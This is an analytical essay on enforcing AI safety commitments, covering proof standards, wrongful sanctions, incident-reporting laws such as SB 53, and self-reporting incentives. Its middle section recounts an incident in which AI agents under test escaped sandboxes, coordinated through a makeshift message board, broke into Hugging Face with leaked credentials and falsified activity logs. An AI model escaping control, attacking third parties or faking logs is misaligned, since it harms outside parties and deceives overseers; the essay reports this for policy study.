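Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that Png's argument fails when a court convicts the wrong person of a real offence (a mistake about identity) rather than convicting someone of an offence that never happened (a mistake about the act). An offender can also be convicted of somebody else's crime. If that risk costs everyone $5, the offender expects to pay $30 and the innocent person $5, so the difference is still $25.

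Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that when a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. If mistakes about identity lower the chance of a correct conviction from 50% to 40%, offenders expect to pay $20 for their own crimes and $5 for other people's. Innocent people also expect to pay the $5, so committing a crime adds $20, as before. The reply is convincing when the court would otherwise have caught the real offender, but weaker when the case would have gone unsolved, because the offender would have escaped punishment anyway.

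The dispute matters less for AI commitments than for burglary. People usually know which company trained a model, and the uncertainty is about whether that company breached its commitment, so Png's argument applies in full. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could be an exception, because an investigator might blame the wrong developer for what an AI agent did.

Other work suggests that Png underestimated the damage from wrongful sanctions. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) showed in *Judicial Errors and Deterrence* that the two errors are no longer equivalent when people dislike risk. A fine hurts a risk-averse company more when it has less money. An honest company has given up the profit from the breach, so a wrongful fine hurts it more than the same fine hurts a company that cheated. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* adds the effect on reputation. If many sanctioned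 companies are innocent, customers learn little about a company from a sanction, and the guilty ones lose less business. The paper concludes that wrongful sanctions therefore weaken deterrence even where Lando's objection would otherwise hold.

### Weighing deterrence against chilling

Everyone in Png's calculation is choosing whether to commit an offence. Kaplow added people considering a lawful, useful act that an enforcer might mistake for an offence. For example, a start-up might cancel the release of a harmless model because a regulator could misread its test results. This loss of useful activity is called chilling. In a simpler paper, *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), Kaplow found that including chilling greatly changes the results.

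Kaplow asks what would happen if the enforcer lowered the evidence threshold slightly. The expected sanction would rise both for people considering a harmful act and for people considering a benign act that looks similar. The table uses numbers from his longer article.

| | Considering a harmful act | Considering a benign act |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sanction | Rises from 100 to 110 | Rises from 10 to 12 |
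| Who gives up the act | Those who would gain 100 to 110 | Those who would gain 10 to 12 |
| Effect on society of each act given up | Gain of about 195 (harm of 300 minus a benefit of about 105) | Loss of about 11 |

On these numbers, a lower threshold is worthwhile if it stops fewer than 18 benign acts for every harmful one. If people considering benign acts already faced an expected sanction of 60, society would lose about 61 from each act they gave up, and the limit would fall to about three benign acts per harmful one. The gain from deterrence also shrinks as sanctions rise. If the expected sanction for the harmful act were already 275, society would gain only about 20 from preventing one more such act.

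The effect of a small change in the evidence threshold depends on how many people are nearly undecided about whether to comply. Kaplow gives the example of firms that might dump waste in a river. If nearly all of them already comply, or if dumping is so profitable that nearly all of them do it, a slightly lower threshold has little effect. It has a large effect when many firms find the decision a close call. For AI, only one or two developers may be nearly undecided at any time, so a small change in the threshold could have no effect or change the behaviour of a whole industry.

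This calculation does not use the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Kaplow argues that this probability should not set the threshold for sanctions, because it takes people's behaviour as given and ignores how much harm the act does. It also depends heavily on the mix of cases before the court. Suppose that harmful acts produce a certain kind of evidence 10% of the time and benign acts 5% of the time. If a court sees 100 cases of each, 10 of the 15 defendants with such evidence are guilty. If it sees only 20 harmful acts and 100 benign ones, 2 of the 7 defendants with it are guilty, and a court that requires a probability of guilt above 50% would let all seven go, even though the evidence against each is the same as in the first case.

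Successful enforcement makes audit flags less reliable as evidence of guilt. If a rule deterred every developer from skipping a required test, noisy audits would still flag some of them, and every flag would be false. An enforcer that looked only at the probability of guilt would then stop punishing anyone. Developers would eventually notice, and skipping the test would become profitable again. To keep deterring them, the enforcer has to be willing to act on evidence that will often be misleading when most developers comply. This is the main reason to prefer better signals to a lower standard of proof.

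A stricter standard of evidence can lead to more wrongful sanctions. It weakens deterrence, and when investigations start only after visible harm, more harm means more investigations, each of which can end in a mistake. Suppose ten incidents a year each carry a 10% risk of a wrongful sanction, so that an enforcer punishes one innocent company a year on average. If a stricter standard halves that risk but the number of incidents triples, the average rises to 1.5. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) found that the best standard differs markedly between investigations of this kind, routine monitoring and random audits. An AI regulator that uses all three should probably not apply the same evidence threshold to each.

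Kaplow concedes that the quantities in his calculation are hard to measure, but he replies that a rule based on the probability of guilt requires much the same information. To estimate that probability, the enforcer must know how many harmful and benign acts come before it, and both numbers depend on how much enforcement deters harmful acts and chills benign ones.

A more basic objection is that it is unfair to punish a company that is probably innocent in order to benefit others. Kaplow judges rules by their effect on everyone's welfare, so he gives this kind of unfairness no separate weight. He cites the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who argued that innocent people have reason to fear both wrongful convictions and the crimes that follow wrongful acquittals. That is a reasonable answer when missed violations endanger the public, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks a state's own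 mistakes are worse than the harms it fails to prevent. Kaplow also accepts that demanding strong evidence can stop officials from abusing their power against political opponents. A government in a dispute with an AI company might be tempted to abuse its power in the same way.

His analysis still gives useful guidance. He favours a low threshold when an act is very harmful, easy to deter and hard to confuse with anything useful. Breaking a promise to monitor a model with Critical capabilities nearly fits this description, since few good projects require switching the monitor off. With a promise to rate models accurately, honest mistakes are hard to tell from breaches. Developers that feared a fine for every mistake would also have a reason to test and publish less. An enforcer should therefore require stronger evidence before it punishes a wrong rating.

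### How large a fine can be before honest developers leave

Chilling can also affect whether companies and states commit at all, since a company can decline to join a voluntary accord and a state can stay out of a treaty. A simple model that a non-specialist published in August 2026 illustrates the problem with invented numbers, which could stand for billions of euros.

A developer can stay outside an agreement and get nothing, join and comply, or join and secretly cheat. Membership is worth V = 0.48, and complying reduces the developer's payoff by K = 0.20. Cheating avoids that reduction and adds another 0.35, but hiding it takes away 0.10, so the net gain from cheating is G = 0.45. The chance of a sanction is p = 50% for a member that cheats and w = 6% for an honest one.

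Cheating does not pay if (p − w) × F > G, which is Png's version of the Becker condition. The fine must therefore exceed 0.45 / 0.44, or about 1.02. An honest developer gets V − K − w × F from joining, and this must be more than zero. The fine must therefore be less than 0.28 / 0.06, or about 4.67. Any fine between these limits works:

**G / (p − w) < F < (V − K) / w**

The model assumes that membership becomes more valuable as the agreement covers more of the world's most advanced AI capacity. V = 0.48 corresponds to 60% coverage. The next table is based on different assumptions.

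| Change | Lowest fine that deters cheating | Highest fine that keeps honest developers in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Honest members face a 20% risk of a sanction | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| The agreement covers 30% of capacity | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Stricter proof: 30% risk for cheats, 2% for honest members | 1.61 | 14.00 |

If honest members face a 20% risk of being wrongly fined, any fine large enough to deter cheating also drives honest developers away. The same happens when the agreement covers few developers. An agreement that starts with few members may therefore have to offer them other benefits, such as access to markets or computing power, before it can threaten serious fines.

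The last row shows an advantage of strict proof that does not appear in Png's calculation. The stricter standard raises the lowest workable fine by more than half but triples the highest one. An agreement that can impose large fines might therefore work best if it combines them with strict proof. But if the law capped fines at 1.5, the stricter standard would not deter cheating.

The model covers one developer that decides once, with fixed values, and compares outcomes only by their average. A real developer might dislike risk, care about its reputation or expect to deal with the same partners for years. Staying outside an agreement is also rarely worth exactly zero, since governments can exclude outsiders from markets, and outside rivals can gain from the restrictions on members. The model also takes the harm from a breach as given, so it shows which fines would keep honest members in, but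 not whether the agreement is worth having. Under a statute such as SB 53, a developer cannot decline to join, though it can respond to the risk of wrongful fines by promising less in its safety framework.

### When the facts are clear but the wording is not

These calculations all assume that the enforcer would recognise a breach if it knew all the facts. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed that this assumption can fail. OpenAI released the model on February 5 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first model to which it gave that status. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

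The two sides largely agreed about what OpenAI had done. It had put safeguards in place against misuse by customers. They disagreed about safeguards against the model itself, which might deceive its developers or sabotage their research when they used it in-house. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring would have been inadequate if the framework had required a full set of safeguards for internal use.

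The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them whenever a model was rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI read it as requiring them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A note in the system card called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

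OpenAI's reading, which adds a second condition, makes some sense because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of a task after an hour is less likely to escape or to sabotage months of research. But the company admitted that its text could give the opposite impression. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, long before anyone had a stake in the answer. This only modestly supports the Midas Project, since a short summary might have left out a second condition. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had come before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets companies change their safety plans as needed, so OpenAI could have fixed the wording first.

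Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this, but the company had no robust test for that ability. The system card reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work on cybersecurity problems. It also reports that the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also applied different standards to cybersecurity and autonomy. It assigned the High rating for cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, but treated the lack of evidence for autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards.

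An enforcer has to judge both what the commitment meant and what the model could do. Suppose it considers two readings equally likely, one under which there was a breach regardless of the model's autonomy and another under which there was a breach only if the model had long-range autonomy. If the enforcer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model had it, the probability of a breach is 50% + (50% × 20%), or 60%. A perfect test that found no such autonomy would lower it only to 50%. Further monitoring could not resolve the remaining doubt, which is about what the commitment meant.

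Schwartz (1998) noted in *Legal Error* that when a legal rule is written in general terms, the judge or jury has to determine what the defendant should have done. Companies then have to guess what the rule requires, which makes wrongful sanctions more likely. A company writes its own safety framework, however, so it can benefit from vague wording by choosing the most convenient reading afterwards. Courts often read unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them, and a regulator could do the same with safety frameworks. That would encourage clear drafting, but it would also punish some honest mistakes and give companies a reason to promise less. It seems most justified when the company noticed the ambiguity before it acted and could easily have removed it.

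The allegation does not appear to have led to a public ruling or any action under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The break-in showed that risks from internal use were real, but because it involved other models, it does not show that the company broke its promise in February.

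California sued OpenAI over that break-in on November 16, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) describes a case about inadequate safeguards and monitoring during testing. The state is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A court could probably decide both claims without settling what the Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

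## What developers must report, and what falls below the line

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in voluntarily. California officials later concluded that the state's reporting rules had not required it to.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

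- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour does not count.

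A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

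Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Legislators added the death-or-injury requirement in late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set shorter deadlines than California's law, but only California's was in force in July 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and most of Illinois's takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

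| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | The developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

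A developer that waits for a full investigation could therefore meet California's deadline but miss the other two. The report can be very short. California's form covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

### Which developers and models the laws cover

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore qualify.

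A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, most duties under SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, but every frontier developer must report incidents. In New York, however, the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers.

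Legislators set a threshold of 10^26 training operations to single out the most advanced models, but it no longer does this reliably. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less training compute than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

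SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents involving their frontier models, but only "encourages" them to report incidents involving smaller models. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to report an incident involving a Claude model below the threshold, however serious the incident, even though that model could be among the most capable in the world.

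Kaplan's statement covers one company, and other developers may use more compute. But he also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, which casts some doubt on forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives one such forecast, of about 30 models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

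By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of covered models and developers. Its review does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders can check. Developers plan their training runs, so they can tell in advance whether they will cross a compute threshold, but this is hard for outsiders to check. A capability threshold would follow the danger more closely, but nobody would know whether a model met it until after some training, and a developer could avoid coverage by testing badly. It might work best to combine the two and cover any model that exceeds the compute threshold or matches the abilities of one that does.

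### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which act on their own over many steps, and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to measure their full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes and could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the agents involved ran on a research model the company never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

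The first sign of trouble came on May 8, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service to get files it needed. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26 some had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity.

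On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service failed on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood why the message board mattered.

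The next day, the agents found a new way to exchange notes, and on July 9 one of them reached the internet through another unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. On July 10, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one such unit to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Mission Local, citing a review by METR, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

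KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network led to a new investigation, in which staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI made its own public disclosure on July 21.

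If the incident had been reportable and the clock had started on July 20, OpenAI would have met both California's deadline of August 4 and a 72-hour deadline of July 23. A regulator applying the "reasonable belief" standard might argue for an earlier start, because OpenAI's staff had already found evidence on July 5 that someone had taken over the package service. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

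### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the duty to report was doubtful.

The agents plainly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they did so by deceiving OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve their task. At that time, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's review, published in late August, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it considerably easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI.

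KQED took the exclusion for evaluations to cover the incident, since OpenAI was running a safety test when the agents escaped. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because the test aimed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on another company. Their reading fits the text better, since the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". The exclusion would not cover the earliest activity on the message board under either reading, because that activity took place in training runs.

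The requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of the mass harm in the statute. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. The law does not specify how large an increase in risk is "material".

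The research model must also have used more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish whether it passed that threshold. A developer has to report an incident only if every condition holds. Suppose a lawyer puts the chance of holding up in court at 70% for deception, 80% for the narrow reading of the exclusion, 40% for increased risk and 90% for the compute requirement. If these conditions are independent, the chance that the incident was reportable is about 20%.

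Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow testified before METR published its findings about the faked logs, so the strongest evidence of deception was not yet public.

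New York's original rule would probably have required the developer to report the break-in. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The National Law Review also lists critical failures of technical controls among the covered events. The state replaced this rule with California's definition in March 2026, four months before the break-in.

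### The case for a lower reporting threshold

Under the current definition, the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived its developer and whether the incident points to a larger danger. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer often cannot tell either until someone has investigated. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but not necessary.

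Arnold and Llerena would also ask developers for more detail. To judge the Hugging Face incident, an official would need to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. California's form has no questions about any of this. They therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and to adjust the reporting rules as the agencies learn which events matter.

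A lower threshold would produce many more reports, most of them about events that turn out to be harmless, and could overwhelm an understaffed agency. Arnold and Llerena propose regular reports for less urgent events, which developers could combine and anonymise. They also propose a simple notice when a full report would distract from stopping the harm. This seems workable because only a few developers build the most advanced models and a report need not lead to a penalty.

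California already requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A summary might mention an event like the Hugging Face incident, but the developer decides what to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a developer can reduce what it has to disclose by assessing less.

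On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had fought an earlier, stricter bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models circumventing a developer's internal security, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

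The monitoring proposal would fill a gap, but it is narrower than Arnold and Llerena's. It concerns attacks on outsiders, so it might not cover a model that took over only its developer's own systems, as the agents had done by early July.

OpenAI made its request near the end of the legislative session. On September 9 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws may improve the signals the state receives, but they do not lower the reporting threshold. In November *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

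### Why a developer might report its own breach

Even a clear duty to report does little if a developer expects to get away with silence. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell examined this problem in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Their solution is to charge those who report themselves a lower penalty, roughly equal to what they would expect to pay on average if they kept quiet. If R is the penalty for a developer that reports, p the probability of a sanction if it does not, and F the full sanction, the developer is willing to report when

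**R ≤ p × F**

Suppose 100 suspicious incidents occur in a year and 70 of them result from breaches. The enforcer investigates 20 of the 100 at random, always finds the truth, and fines each developer in breach $100 million, so a breach costs a developer $20 million on average. If the enforcer instead offers a penalty of just under $20 million to anyone who reports, all 70 developers in breach have a reason to come forward. The enforcer then has to investigate only a fifth of the other 30 incidents, so it carries out six investigations instead of 20. Deterrence hardly changes, because a breach still costs almost $20 million.

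Reporting also benefits developers that dislike risk, because they pay a known amount instead of facing an uncertain penalty. But the enforcer must keep investigating some unreported incidents, or developers could avoid paying by not reporting.

The arrangement works less well when detection is unlikely. If the probability of detection, p, is 1%, the penalty for a reported breach can be no more than $1 million, so a developer that stands to gain $50 million will commit the breach and then report it. Self-reporting saves money on investigations, but it cannot make up for a sanction too weak to deter the breach. Offering a complete amnesty to attract more reports would weaken deterrence further.

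Publicity creates a further difficulty. Let X be the cost of lawsuits and lost customers once a breach becomes known, whether through a report or an investigation. A developer that reports pays R + X. One that stays silent expects to pay p × (F + X). It therefore reports only when

**R ≤ p × F − (1 − p) × X**

If F is $100 million and X is $10 million, a 20% chance of a sanction lets the enforcer penalize developers who report by up to $12 million without deterring them from reporting. If the chance is only 5%, the enforcer would have to pay them at least $4.5 million to report. If F is instead $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and X is unchanged, even a full amnesty would attract reports only if the chance of a sanction were above about 91%.

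Keeping reports confidential reduces X, but customers and other developers learn less from each case. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers developers a confidential portal. The laws make less use of the other half of Kaplow and Shavell's idea, lower penalties for those who report. New York's penalty clause, for example, bases the amount on severity and includes no discount for developers that report.

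Kaplow and Shavell also assume that offenders know what they have done, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. A discount for reporting could discourage monitoring if a developer that finds a breach is sanctioned while one that never looks is unlikely to be. The discount therefore works best alongside a separate duty to monitor.

### Penalties for false declarations

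A developer can also file a misleading report. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulates a related problem, in which a company seeking a safety certificate for an AI system has to declare what people use the system for. Auditors test the system on the declared mix of uses, so the company gains by exaggerating the share of uses in which the system rarely fails.

The simulation covered 500 invented cases, each with eight uses and failure rates between 1% and 12%. The company declared a mix of uses, choosing whichever declaration paid best. A system got a certificate if it failed no more than 11 of 400 trials, a standard designed to reject systems that fail at least 5% of the time in real use. The regulator later observed the real mix of uses and imposed a penalty. Part of the penalty grew with the square of the gap between the declared and real mix, and the rest did not depend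 on the declaration.

In the table, a penalty weight of 1 means the multiplier on this score equals the value of the certificate. The last column covers the 421 cases where the real failure rate was above 5%.

| Penalty weight | Companies that declared truthfully | Chance that an unsafe system got a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

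At a weight of 10, about one company in eight still misreported, but the lies were so small that unsafe systems got certificates no more often than if every company had been honest. deVadoss proved that in general no finite penalty of this kind eliminates all lies, because the gain from a tiny lie is proportional to its size while the penalty grows with the square of its size.

Honest companies also pay the part of the penalty that does not depend on the declaration, a drawback the simulation does not capture. At a weight of 10, that part averages about 7.8 times the value of the certificate, so an honest company would not apply if it had a choice. The regulator could refund that part without weakening the incentive to tell the truth.

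The idea would be harder to apply to incident reports. The regulator in the simulation can check each declaration against records of real use, which a cloud provider or app store might hold. But the developer may be the only one with logs of an internal test, and in the Hugging Face incident the agents had falsified some of those logs.

### What reaches outside evaluators

Where the law does not require a report, outsiders depend on the access a developer chooses to give. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, their review covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had kept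 its commitments.

Employees can fill such gaps, but doing so is risky. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

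The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, including details of security flaws that attackers could use. But colleagues who cannot tell which conversations with METR are acceptable will probably say less, even if OpenAI applied its policy fairly in these three cases. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, but METR is a private organisation, so telling it something is not the same as reporting to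 the state. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, what staff may tell the evaluators.

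## When minor breaches should go unpunished

After a developer discloses a breach, the enforcer must decide whether it is serious enough to punish. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy had found four instances where it had not met the full letter of the policy. These were probably too minor to punish. Anthropic's policy page still lists them (Anthropic, 2026).

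In one instance, Anthropic finished a set of model evaluations three days after its policy's three-month deadline. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one area to show the required safety margin. According to the company's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), all of these posed minimal risk. Staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests, and the results were still far enough from the dangerous levels. This is easy to believe about the delay, but the missing techniques are a little more worrying because leaving them out could have made a model look safer than it was.

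A lapse Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 was much more serious. The company had promised extra safeguards for models that could meaningfully help someone make biological weapons. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block such help did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs, so nobody could find misuse without searching the raw transcripts. Anthropic later had a model screen every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly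 concerning misuse.

The two lapses differed in severity, although neither caused any known harm. The late tests added three days to a wait that the policy already allowed to last three months. The missing filters gave tens of thousands of people, many of them poorly vetted, an opportunity to get dangerous help for eleven months, and the missing logs hid what they did with it. Anthropic itself concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. An enforcer that looked only at damage would treat the two lapses alike, so a severity threshold should depend on what a breach could have caused and on whether it disabled the means of detecting harm.

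### What it means to ignore a breach

People who want an enforcer to ignore minor breaches may have different responses in mind. The table shows how four of them would apply to the late evaluations.

| Response | What the enforcer does | What it knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Never checks when developers finish their tests | Nothing |
| Recording only | Notes the delay in its files | This developer was late once |
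| Requiring correction | Tells the developer to fix its scheduling and checks the result | Whether the cause is gone |
| Waiving the penalty | Formally finds a breach but imposes no fine | This developer has a breach on its record, so a second one is a repeat |

The differences matter most when a developer repeats a breach. An enforcer that kept a record can ask why the developer's tests are always late, while one that never looked will treat the fifth late test like the first. Requiring correction burdens the developer even without a fine, sometimes more than a small fine would. The enforcer can also combine responses, for example by waiving a penalty if the developer corrects the problem.

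### The case for tolerance

Enforcement can cost more than the harm it prevents, which is why Becker concluded that some offenders should generally go unpunished. Suppose an investigation costs the regulator and the developer $300,000 between them, and a late test does $20,000 of expected harm. The case is worth bringing only if it prevents more than 15 further delays. It might do so in an industry with thousands of factories, but probably not among a handful of AI developers that run such tests a few times a year.

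Small breaches are also the hardest to tell from noise. Suppose a developer promises that its monitor will cover at least 99% of what its AI agents do, and an auditor checks a random sample of 1,000 actions. On average, the sample will contain 10 uncovered actions if the developer covers exactly 99%, and 15 if it covers 98.5%. If the enforcer acts on 15 or more, it catches about half of the developers at 98.5%, but also penalizes about 8% of those at 99%, who kept the promise. For a serious breach, such as coverage of only 95%, the enforcer could act only on 25 or more uncovered actions and still catch nearly every offender, with almost no false alarms.

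An enforcer should not punish a developer on the basis of one inconclusive audit, but it should keep auditing. In a sample of 10,000 actions, a cut-off of 125 uncovered actions would catch about 98% of developers with 98.5% coverage and wrongly flag about 1% of compliant ones. An enforcer that recorded ten inconclusive audits of the same developer could get much the same result by combining them.

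Treating small breaches leniently can keep developers from committing larger ones, an effect Stigler described as marginal deterrence. Suppose a developer saves $3 million by finishing its tests late and $10 million by skipping them, and a legal cap on fines limits the expected penalty for skipping to $8 million. At that maximum, the developer still gains $2 million by skipping the tests. If lateness goes unpunished, it gains $3 million by running them late, so it does that instead. If lateness carries an expected penalty of $2 million, running them late gains it only $1 million, so it skips them.

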